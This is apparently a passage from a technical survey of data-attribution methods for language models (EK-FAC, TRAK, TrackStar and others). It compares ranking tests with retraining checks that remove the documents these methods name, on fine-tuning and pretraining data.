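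The EK-FAC results are better evidence that irrelevant tokens lower recall by themselves. Under cross-entropy and without distractors, keeping only the top ten tokens raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89, even though all the documents had similar lengths. The same step hardly helped the other methods. EK-FAC may differ because dividing by the curvature of the loss partly restores directions in which every gradient has become small, but Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

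The calculations are much slower than a word search. With 5,000 documents, the runs that produced EK-FAC and two simpler scores took about 39 hours per model on one GPU, while BM25 took a few seconds on a CPU.

The repaired score also measures something slightly different. The model was trained by minimising cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy gradient correctly describes what one more training step on a document would do. When the model is already certain of "Tarsk", that step would hardly change anything. The log-odds gradient gives the token the weight it would have without that certainty. This makes sense for finding where the model learned the fact, because the token had a large gradient while the fact was still new. Yu and colleagues arrived at the change after finding that TRAK worked better without its 1 − p weight, rather than deriving it from a theory of what the model had learned.

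TracIn also uses gradients from earlier in training, which should in principle avoid the problem. But Yu and colleagues saved each run at eight evenly spaced points, and at N = 1 the model had already trained on every document about 25 times by the first point. This may be why TracIn did only somewhat better than Grad-Dot, with an average recall of 0.21 compared with 0.07. With log-odds gradients, TracIn found every proponent when there were no distractors.

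### Why redundancy lowers recall

Neither dilution nor saturation explains why recall falls as N rises. The documents are about as long at N = 50 as at N = 1, so the evidence is no more diluted. Saturation should be milder at N = 50, because the model trains on each document only four times instead of 200, and its final training loss is higher.

Much of TRAK's fall in recall comes from compression. The standard version reduces each gradient, which has 130 million entries here, to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers instead, recall at N = 50 rose from 0.07 to 0.51. Removing the 1 − p weight from the standard version left recall at 0.07. TRAK's curve, the steepest in the results, is therefore largely due to how it compresses gradients, and would be a poor guide to how redundancy affects attribution in general.

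The wider version still fell from 0.97 to 0.51, and EK-FAC also fell. A likely reason is that many documents share the credit for a fact. Akyürek and colleagues suggested this for mT5, which had been pretrained on many similar sentences, so each might leave only a weak signal. If 50 documents state that f7 returns v7, leaving out one of them should change very little, and a method that estimates this effect should give each a low score. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to average over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle such redundancy. Yu and colleagues used a single model for each set of scores, so their results may understate how well the full method performs.

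The signal is still present at high redundancy. With both repairs, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC had a recall of at least 0.99 at N = 50, with or without distractors.

### Does perfect recall mean tracing the fact?

In Function Bindings, the much simpler method of ranking documents by how often they contain one token could also reach a recall of 1.00. For f7, that token is v7, which occurs only in the documents about f7 and in their distractors. Each fact document has to demonstrate the function on four inputs, so it normally contains v7 several times, whereas a distractor contains it once.

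Log-odds gradients emphasize these answer tokens, and an average over the top ten is higher for documents that contain many of them. The repaired methods may therefore succeed partly by matching the answer, without detecting that the document links it to f7. Akyürek and colleagues had included a baseline that only matched answers, but Yu and colleagues did not.

The distractors' short length adds to the doubt. The top-ten rule tends to favour long documents because they have more chances to contain ten high-scoring tokens. This puts CATT's distractors at a disadvantage, since they are the shortest documents in the set, but it could favour long irrelevant documents in a real training set. A harder distractor would be a full page about g7 that repeats v7 as often as the true sources do.

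Rule Routings is a better test, because every document contains both possible answers, Cedar and Birch, and all the documents have similar lengths. The repairs helped much less there, raising EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55 and Grad-Dot's from 0.04 to 0.31. In one example, changing the loss to log-odds shifted the highest scores from the object names to the queue names, and moved a true source from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. But the queue names alone can't show which of the 50 rules a document teaches.

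Poor learning can't explain the failures. EK-FAC's repaired recall on this task fell from 0.87 at N = 5 to 0.20 at N = 30, even though the models had learned the rules much better at N = 30.

Shared layout may partly explain why the evidence gets lost. Every routing document lists eight cases in the same format before stating its rule, and Kim and colleagues found that gradients reflect an answer's format more than its content. They also examined the training examples that LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, selected for several benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, examples with letter answers made up a share of the selection 3.7 times as large as their share of the pool. Kim and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy gradients, so it is still unclear whether log-odds gradients depend less on format.

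Choosing how many tokens to keep is another difficulty. Yu and colleagues did not tune the number separately for each task, and several small values worked well on Function Bindings. Rule Routings needed more tokens, presumably because a rule takes more words to state than a single value. An auditor of a real model has no labelled sources to help choose the number.

Finally, every CATT answer is a single token, so saturation of the query multiplies all the documents' scores by the same factor, 1 − p, and cannot change their order. In a longer answer, each token has a different factor. If a model had to complete a query with "a river port called Tarsk", cross-entropy would give more weight to the word to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and documents that shared that word could rise in the ranking. The change to log-odds also helped on FTRACE-TREx, which has longer answers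 and natural sentences, but Yu and colleagues measured that benefit by removing documents and retraining the model.

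## Removing the named documents and training again

Ranking tests compare a method's choices with a list of documents that state the fact. The list shows which documents support the answer, but not which ones led the model to give it. The model may have already learned the fact before it saw a listed document, and documents that don't state the fact may have helped teach it. For example, a model can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

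*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. A corroborative attribution compares the information in a source with the information in the output. It doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from another model. A contributive attribution can identify only training documents, and it concerns their effect on one particular model. Park and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a search engine can find supporting documents, but finding the documents that caused an output requires a method that depends on the model.

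The retraining check directly tests whether the documents a method names caused the model to learn the fact. If they did, a model trained without them should be worse at recalling the fact.

### From a ranking to a retrained model

The check follows these steps:

1. Score every training document against the query and its answer, and sort the documents by score.
2. Remove the top B documents, where B is the removal budget.
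3. Go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train it on the remaining documents. Repeat this with several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the data.
4. Train further models with the same seeds on the full set and on comparison sets.
5. Ask every model the reworded queries and compare the probabilities of the correct answer.

Each comparison set rules out a different explanation for a fall:

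| Documents removed | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| None | How much the answer varies between training runs |
| B random documents | The effect of training on less text |
| BM25's top B documents | Whether scores taken from the model add anything to word matching |
| All proponents | How far the answer falls when no document states the fact |

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) uses the random comparison on models that make predictions from tables of data. The researchers fixed a training set of 5,000 synthetic tasks, removed the tasks an attribution method ranked highest, the tasks it ranked lowest, or a random set, and trained again. They judged the method by how much more harm came from removing its top choices than from removing a random set of the same size. They repeated the random removal four times to see how much its effect varied.

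If the planted documents are the only source of a fact, removing all the proponents and training again should leave the model no better at answering than it is for a fact it was never taught. If the model still answers correctly, the list of proponents is incomplete. If removing the documents a method chose makes the model do even worse than on an untaught fact, the removal has probably damaged something besides the planted fact.

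The budget also has to suit the redundancy N. With a budget of two, even a perfect ranking leaves one of the three documents about Orla Venn in the training set. Testing several budgets, including one equal to N, shows whether a method fails because its ranking is poor or because the budget is too small.

The outcome should show whether the fact has weakened in every phrasing. Let a be the correct answer, qⱼ one of J reworded queries, and S the number of seeds. For seed s, pₛ is the probability of the answer after training on the full set, and pₛ⁻ is its probability after training on the reduced set. The fall for one query is

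Fⱼ = (1/S) Σₛ [log pₛ(a | qⱼ) − log pₛ⁻(a | qⱼ)]

and the two results to report are

mean fall = (1/J) Σⱼ Fⱼ

smallest fall = minⱼ Fⱼ

With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.69 in log-probability means the probability has halved, and a fall of 2.3 means it has dropped to a tenth. For a single-token answer, the fall equals the rise in the query's loss, which influence functions are meant to predict. Results should be averaged across seeds before taking the minimum, because the smallest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low.

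Park and colleagues also proposed a test that trains 100 to 500 models, each on a random subset of the data, instead of removing the top documents. The experimenter predicts each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in its subset, then measures how well the predicted order of the models matches the real one. This measure, called the linear datamodeling score, tests all of a method's attribution scores, not only the highest.

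It works poorly for redundant facts, though. If each subset contains a random half of the documents, about one subset in eight contains none of the three documents about Venn. For a fact with ten documents, only about one subset in a thousand contains none of them, and for a fact with fifty, almost no subset does. Nearly every model would then reproduce the fact, leaving little variation for the scores to predict.

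### A worked case

Suppose that one method names only Document 1, "Orla Venn was born in Tarsk", which is nearly a copy of the first query below. Another method names all three documents. These invented figures give the probability of "Tarsk" after each removal:

| Reworded query | Nothing removed | Near-copy removed | Every wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The town where Orla Venn was born is" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
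| "The birthplace of Orla Venn is" | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| "Orla Venn comes from the town of" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| **Mean fall** | | 0.48 | 2.71 |
| **Smallest fall** | | 0.03 | 2.48 |

Removing the near-copy lowers the first log-probability by log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and the other two by about 0.03 each. The smallest fall shows that the model can still produce the birthplace and has lost little more than its answer to one phrasing of the question, although the mean fall of 0.48 suggests a moderate effect on the fact. Removing every wording of the fact makes both the mean and the smallest fall large, so no phrasing still retrieves it.

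The example also shows why scores for single documents may poorly predict the effect of removing them together. Park and colleagues note that most attribution methods assume the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. Even if removing each of the other two documents alone also gave a mean fall of 0.48, the three effects would add up to only 1.45, about half the actual fall of 2.71.

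Removing Document 1 may lower performance only slightly even if the model learned from it, because Documents 2 and 3 may be enough to teach the fact. The experimenter can test whether Document 1 is also enough by training another model with it but without the other two. If that model answers all three queries correctly, Document 1 is enough by itself.

### TRAK's retraining experiment

Park and colleagues used a retraining check to find out why TRAK did worse than BM25 on FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark of real facts from Wikipedia. In the ranking test, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.77 for BM25 and 0.09 for TracIn. The model was a 300-million-parameter version of mT5, about half the size of the one Akyürek and colleagues used.

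They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they took the 500 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, combined the 50 lists, and removed every example on them. They did the same with BM25's rankings, and in a third training set they removed all the labelled proponents. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on each reduced set and averaged the results over eight models:

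| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12% |

The model kept almost nine in ten of its answers after the labelled proponents were removed. It should have lost most of them if those documents had been the only source of these facts. Removing the documents TRAK chose had about three times as large an effect, even though TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding the labelled proponents.

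Park and colleagues suggest three explanations. Some labels may be wrong, although they doubt that wrong labels alone could produce such a large difference. The model may also combine facts from separate documents. It could learn from one that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt, then name the country, although neither document counts as a proponent. Or it may learn from the form of a sentence, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it call a person from Korea "Korean".

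Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low rank reflects a flaw in the benchmark, not in TRAK. The retraining result supports this as far as the labels are concerned, but the third explanation raises a difficulty. A sentence about Bulgarians can affect an answer about Koreans without containing any evidence about Korea. Removing the documents TRAK named may therefore have caused the larger fall in accuracy partly because some of them teach a general pattern. Park and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 50 chosen facts, so we can't tell whether accuracy on other facts fell too.

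Another possible explanation is that mT5 had already nearly learned many of these facts during pretraining. Training on any large set of similar examples could then be enough for it to produce the answers, whether or not the set included the proponents.

### The 2026 rerun

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of the same size and better controls. Park and colleagues had compared their retrained models with the original model, which answered all 50 facts correctly because they had chosen facts it got right. Yu and colleagues also retrained on the full data with eight new seeds. These models got 80% to 92% of the facts right, averaging 86%. Retraining alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, even though the test included only facts that the original model already answered correctly halfway through training.

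If retraining alone caused a similar drop in the 2023 models, the falls of 10% for BM25 and 12% for the proponents could be entirely due to the new seeds. TRAK would still differ from the other two, because the same drop would affect all three.

The rerun also gave every method the same budget of documents to remove. In the 2023 design, methods whose lists for different facts overlap more remove fewer documents. In Yu and colleagues' runs, that design would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 documents, depending on the method. They instead cycled through the 50 facts, removing the next-ranked document for each until they reached the budget. The largest budget, 11,522 documents, equals the number of labelled proponents and is about 0.7% of the training set.

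This table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, measured against models trained on the full set with the same seeds. "Log-odds" and "top ten" mark the changes of loss and of token averaging that had improved recall on CATT:

| Choice of documents | B = 2,000 | B = 5,000 | B = 11,522 | Share of proponents removed at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% |
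| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| Grad-Dot, original | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds and top ten | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% |
| EK-FAC, original | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |
| Labelled proponents | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% |

The change of loss explains nearly all of the improvement. With that change alone, the fall at the largest budget grew to 44 points for EK-FAC and 22 for Grad-Dot. TRAK's fall grew from 8 to 40 points, and this comes entirely from the loss because TRAK's compressed gradients give no scores for single tokens. On CATT, by contrast, averaging only the top tokens rather than all of them had greatly raised the recall of EK-FAC and Grad-Dot when the training set contained distractors.

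These results show even more clearly than those from 2023 that the documents supporting a fact are not always the ones that cause the model to answer correctly. Removing BM25's choices took out three-quarters of the proponents but lowered accuracy by only 15 points. Removing the choices of the improved version of EK-FAC took out little more than a quarter of the proponents and lowered accuracy by 46 points. A ranking test that used the proponents as labels would place BM25 above EK-FAC.

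The rerun only weakly reproduced one part of the 2023 result, TRAK's lead over BM25. Park and colleagues had measured a fall of 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25. In the rerun, TRAK with its original score was ahead of BM25 by only 5 or 6 points at the two smaller budgets, and it was behind at the largest, by 8 points to 15. The 15-point figure comes from only three seeds and has a standard error of five points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues scored documents with one model, whereas the original method averaged over ten. They also left formatting tokens out of the loss and used a smaller budget. Their results don't show which of these differences matters.

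They also measured how the removals affected accuracy on 5,797 other newly learned facts that shared a relation, such as a profession or a birthplace, with one of the 50. At the largest budget, accuracy fell by 14 points with the improved EK-FAC, 12 with the improved TRAK and 8 with the improved Grad-Dot. It fell by only 2 points with BM25 and 1 with the proponents. No removal changed accuracy on facts with other relations by more than 4 points.

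The improved methods therefore find documents that teach a relation's answer pattern, as the Bulgarian example suggests. Subtracting the fall on these related facts leaves about 32 points for EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK and 15 for Grad-Dot, compared with 13 for BM25. This rough correction suggests that most of the effect of EK-FAC and TRAK is specific to the chosen facts. It also nearly eliminates Grad-Dot's lead over BM25.

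### Removing planted false answers

Jiao and colleagues came closer to a retraining check with planted facts. Their models had learned false answers, such as "Canada" where the truth was "Italy". For each altered entity, the researchers removed the ten examples that a method ranked highest, then trained again. They tested each new model on the questions that had drawn the planted answer from the original model in all five of its test runs. The original rate on these questions was therefore 100%. The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the planted answer, in percent:

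| Ranking used for removal | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Activations | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Gradients, dot product | 17.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| Gradients, cosine | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |

Methods based on the angle between gradients did best overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing activations and taking the cosine of gradients found almost the same share of the proponents in the ranking test. After retraining, however, the planted answer survived 20 times as often when the removed documents had been chosen by comparing activations.

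These drops are suspiciously large, however. Each altered entity had about 60 false examples, so removing ten left at least 50. Yet even removing the examples selected by BM25 cut the rate from 100% to between 18% and 27%. Much of this drop may come from retraining itself, since Jiao and colleagues used only questions for which one particular model always gave the planted answer. They did not report results from retraining with nothing removed or with random examples removed. They also averaged over five rounds of questioning rather than five training runs, so the differences between methods may partly be seed noise.

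They ran a similar test on their version of FTRACE. For Llama-3.1-8B, LESS placed 3.6% of the proponents in its top 50, compared with 86.6% for BM25. After they removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained, the model still got 29.3% of the facts right when LESS had ranked the examples and 39.3% when BM25 had. This is the same reversal that Yu and colleagues observed, but the test had no control, so the result could again be partly noise or general damage to the model.

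### When the fact survives removal

A removal can fail because the training set still contains the fact in a form that nobody looked for. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much this matters for real facts. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, from which they had removed sentences about 500 facts. They chose the sentences by matching names, not by attribution. The models then had to prefer the right answer to four plausible wrong ones in Persian, with scores averaged over five sentence templates:

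| Removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The random removal shows that losing about 8% of the text does no harm by itself. Removing the sentences that name both the subject and the answer, which are the ones that could state the fact, caused less than half the fall that came from removing every mention of the subject. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also picks up facts from neighbouring sentences, when one names the subject and the next names the answer. In a test with planted facts, it is therefore safer to remove whole documents than single sentences, and to check any remaining document that mentions the subject.

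Replacing the removed text with other text can also affect the model. When Oji and colleagues replaced the subject's sentences with neutral ones that kept the name, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the repeated neutral sentences may have weakened what the model knew from English, or that duplicated text harmed the model more generally.

The result also depends on which wrong answers the test offers. After every mention of the subject was removed, accuracy was 42.4% with randomly chosen wrong answers but 32.4% with plausible ones. A model can often guess that someone with a Persian name comes from an Iranian city, so a test with random wrong answers makes a fact look as if it had survived. For Orla Venn, the experimenter should compare "Tarsk" with other invented towns that the training documents describe in similar terms.

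### Seed noise and shared damage

The smaller the effect of a removal, the more training runs it takes to measure. To measure the effect of removing single documents, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on 1,024 text sequences, leaving out each of 50 sequences in turn. Doing this with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, every run started from the same parameters and used the same order and grouping of the data, so that the missing sequence was as nearly as possible the only difference. The researchers chose the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test covers more than the documents a method ranks highest.

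Removing a large group of documents has a bigger effect, so fewer seeds are enough. With eight seeds, the standard errors for the gradient methods in Yu and colleagues' experiment were at most four points. But these errors cover only differences between retraining runs, because every figure uses the same 50 facts and scores from a single fine-tuned model. If facts respond independently, choosing another 50 could easily change a 40-point fall by about seven points.

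Testing all 50 facts with one removal saves compute, since retraining separately for each would have needed 50 times as many runs. But the removals can interfere with one another. A document removed for one person's birthplace may also have helped the model answer questions about another's, and the joint removal counts both losses. Facts with different relations should interfere less, and a few single-fact removals would show whether the interference is serious.

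Removing random documents is not enough to detect this kind of damage. Few documents in a random set from a large corpus are about birthplaces, so the model can still answer birthplace questions in general after they are removed. A stricter control would remove the same number of documents about other people's birthplaces. If this lowers the probability of "Tarsk" as much as removing the documents named by the attribution method does, the method has found documents that teach the model how to answer birthplace questions rather than the ones that taught it this fact.

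In a small fine-tuning set, random removal has the opposite problem, because it may remove a proponent by chance. Oji and colleagues avoided this by keeping every sentence that named a subject or an answer. If the number of training steps stays fixed after removal, the model trains on the remaining documents more often, so every comparison set of the same size should use the same number of steps.

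### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes the right one. If the probability of "Tarsk" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers correctly and accuracy stays at 100%, although the log-probability has fallen by 0.55. If two towns are nearly tied, a fall from 0.34 to 0.32 in the right town's probability can make the answer wrong. In the worked case, removing the near-copy leaves "Tarsk" as the most likely answer to at least two of the three queries. If "Tarsk" also stays ahead on the first query, accuracy doesn't show how much that answer weakened.

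The experiments on FTRACE-TREx and on planted false answers all reported accuracy or exact matches. Park and colleagues used a continuous measure in an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the highest-ranked training examples and retrained ten times, then measured how similar the model's representations of the image and the caption still were. Removing the 400 examples TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the examples TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. A measure that recorded only whether the model still matched the pair would have missed such partial losses.

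Log-probability has its own weakness, since it gives great weight to changes among very small probabilities. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9 to the result for that query, more than a fall from 0.80 to 0.05 does, even though the model was already unlikely to give the answer at 0.05. Reporting the probabilities alongside the mean and smallest falls reveals these cases.

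### The experiment that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine planted facts, a removal chosen by attribution, and measurement across several phrasings of the question. The closest ones each lack at least one part:

| Study | Are the facts planted? | Does attribution choose the removal? | Are there several phrasings per fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
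| Yu and colleagues, retraining on FTRACE-TREx | No | Yes | No |
| Jiao and colleagues | False answers, but the examples do not state the traced claim | Yes | No |
| Oji and colleagues | No | No, they matched names | Yes, but combined into one accuracy figure |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No removal | Yes, for ranking only |

Most of the materials for the missing experiment already exist. CATT has facts with a known number of documents, and its training runs are short. Yu and colleagues used it for ranking tests but used FTRACE-TREx for retraining, which took 240 fine-tuning runs to cover three methods in a total of ten versions, each with three budgets and eight seeds. Running the experiment on CATT would require more ways of asking about each function than "The output of f7(67) is". FakeWiki has the reworded questions but would need cleaner labels.

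## The same tests on pretraining data

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, but nearly all the attribution tests described so far used fine-tuning. Pretraining makes every part of a test harder. Scoring every document for one query takes hundreds of millions of gradient computations. Experimenters have to search for the documents that state a real fact, and they will miss some. A proper retraining check requires training again from scratch, perhaps without a large part of the corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that removed 30% of the pretraining data to exclude documents containing both names from any one of a set of factual questions.

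Researchers have inserted invented facts into pretraining data to study how models learn them, but the main attribution tests at pretraining scale use real facts. These tests avoid full retraining by using methods that need less compute, such as training on one extra document or rerunning a short stretch of pretraining.

### Scoring every passage of a web corpus

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus on which they had pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model. The method first processes the loss gradient ∇L(z) of each text z, which can be a training passage or a query with its answer:

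G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

A passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its G and the query's G.

Reading from right to left, √V is the typical size of each gradient entry during training. Dividing by it stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the result. P is a random matrix that compresses the billions of entries to 65,536. R describes which directions are large across many gradients, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks those directions. Chang and colleagues computed R partly from the queries, so the multiplication also shrinks about a thousand directions that reflect the question template more than any one fact. Taking the cosine removes differences in vector length, which would otherwise favour long passages.

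The compressed gradients filled 87 terabytes, but Chang and colleagues could compute them once and reuse them for every query. They traced 5,415 real facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", where the answer is "USA". They traced the correct answer even for the 1,592 facts that the model got wrong. For those facts, the test can show only which documents would support the answer, not where the model learned it.

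They ran two searches. One covered the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. The model had trained on C4, not on this collection, so it had not necessarily learned from the sentences that ranked highly. The other search covered C4, which has no such labels, so a second language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. A manual check found that 13% of its positive judgments and 11% of its negative ones were wrong.

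### Adding a document instead of removing it

Pretraining the model again without the retrieved passages would have taken far too much compute, so Chang and colleagues tested the effect of extra training on them instead. In their tail-patch test, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the rise over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query. For Orla Venn, this would mean training the finished model for one more step on Document 2 and checking whether "Tarsk" becomes more probable after "The birthplace of Orla Venn is".

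In the table, MRR is the mean reciprocal rank, and the tail-patch score is the average rise in percentage points. Gecko is a text-embedding model that compares texts by meaning without using the model under study.

| Ranking | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 | not tested | not tested |
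| Cosine of gradients | 0.300 | +0.71 | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |
| Labelled sentences | correct by definition | +0.52 | no labels | no labels |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact. On C4, its top ten included at least one such passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But one training step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as a step on one retrieved by BM25. On the Wikipedia sentences, those retrieved by TrackStar also had more effect than those labelled as stating the fact.

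Rewording the prompts did not change this pattern. When Chang and colleagues replaced prompts like "X was born in the city of:" with ones like "The birthplace of X is", TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.365 to 0.299, while BM25's stayed near 0.6. TrackStar's tail-patch score was still much higher than BM25's, at 0.79 versus 0.22. This is a weaker test than rewording a query about a planted fact, because these facts are real and some training passages probably use the new wording too.

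TRAK's result confirms that small candidate sets make attribution methods look better than they are. Its MRR was 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query, as in the original FTRACE test, but fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. The low score was partly due to the 1 − p weight, which Yu and colleagues later found to favour distractors. Applying the weight to each token instead of to the whole document raised the MRR to 0.122.

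Chang and colleagues also tried log-odds gradients in TrackStar, and the results almost didn't change. But they multiplied each token's gradient by 1 − p, which turns it back into the cross-entropy gradient. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the change of loss that worked well on CATT.

### Why the two rankings disagree

A passage can make an answer more probable without stating the fact. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, to which the answer was "Addis Ababa", TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title. Neither passage mentions Shumye's death, but both could strengthen the model's association between the first name and the city. Across all queries, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

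Other passages supported an inference. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. A few results were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was formed.

These examples suggest that the tail-patch test needs a control question. A passage that repeats "Tarsk" many times might raise the probability of "Tarsk" after questions about both Orla Venn and Ivo Marn. The test would count the whole rise on the Venn question as influence on the fact about Venn. Subtracting the rise on the Marn question would show how much is specific to Venn.

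Saturation may also make the documents that state a fact look less influential than they were. The finished model had already trained on C4 twice, so further training on the passages it learned a fact from may have had little effect. The results are consistent with this: the labelled sentences' tail-patch score was less than half of TrackStar's for facts the model already answered correctly (0.32 against 0.69), but more than three-quarters of it for facts the model got wrong (1.10 against 1.42).

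The tail-patch test therefore measures what the model would learn from a document now, which can differ from what it learned from that document during pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

The test also measures almost the same quantity that gradient methods estimate, since a dot product of gradients approximates the effect of one training step. TrackStar's high tail-patch score shows that its estimate of this effect works, but is weaker evidence that it found the documents the model learned from. Gradient methods can still score poorly on the test. The dot product without scaling for length scored only +0.04 on C4, because it often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

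As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar ranked the documents that state the facts higher. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on such documents. If so, results from small models may understate how well attribution can trace facts in large ones.

### Rerunning a stretch of pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents and retrained, but only for short parts of pretraining. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model family with published training data and checkpoints. They looked for facts that a model got wrong at every checkpoint before a certain one, then got right at that checkpoint and every later one up to a chosen point. For each group of these facts, they went back to the last checkpoint before the model got them right, changed the training data for the next 150 or 500 steps, and reran those steps.

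Each fact paired a subject with an answer, such as France and Paris, and the model had to pick the answer from a list. In one version of the experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in the stretch that contained both names (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents). In the other, they replaced every document that contained either name (17.3% to 43.7%). The replacements came from later training data and nearly always had the same number of tokens as the originals.

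Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that contained either name prevented the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the larger replacement hadn't made the models worse overall.

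Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may already have learned part of each fact from documents before the stretch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger replacement also left those earlier documents in place, and the model still failed to learn the facts. Documents in the stretch that contained only one of the names must also have mattered. They may have held evidence about the fact, or just kept the model familiar with the two names. Replacing every document that mentions Paris, for example, also removes hundreds of training steps' worth of practice at producing the word "Paris".

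Some of the questions contain their own answer, such as "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari" and "Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester". For these, Nadkarni and colleagues counted a document as containing both names only if the answer also appeared separately from the subject. The smaller replacement therefore left in documents that mentioned only "Ferrari 365", although they could teach the model to connect the car with Ferrari. The larger replacement removed them. Nadkarni and colleagues don't say how many questions had this overlap, so it's unclear how much of the remaining accuracy it explains.

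They also tested using search engines to choose which documents to remove. For multiple-choice exam questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents in the stretch that BM25 ranked highest for each question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%, still well above the 25.0% baseline. Using DPR, which compares texts with a trained neural network, lowered it only to 59.4%. Preliminary tests with 2,000 documents per question gave nearly the same results, so removing more documents would probably not have been enough to close the gap to the baseline.

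Many of the removed documents did not contain the answer. GPT-5 judged samples of the documents these searches found, and between 9.8% and 61.3% had enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. GPT-5's agreement with a human judge was only moderate. Nadkarni and colleagues did not use gradients to choose the removals, but they note that their procedure could use influence functions for this.

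Their experiments have two other limits as tests of fact tracing. They tested each subject and answer in only one phrasing, so the model might still have given a fact they counted as suppressed if asked in different words. Even retraining on the same data in the same order gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is split across processors, so they repeated each run three or five times.

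### Pretraining with and without a fact's sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier documents by pretraining small GPT-2 models from scratch. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They then trained a second version of each without the sentences about the facts being tested.

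Sindlinger and colleagues took their questions from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts with three templates for each relation, such as "X was born in Y", "X's place of birth is Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer above all the others in all three templates. They kept the facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus, which left 3,221 for Wikipedia and 601 for Common Corpus.

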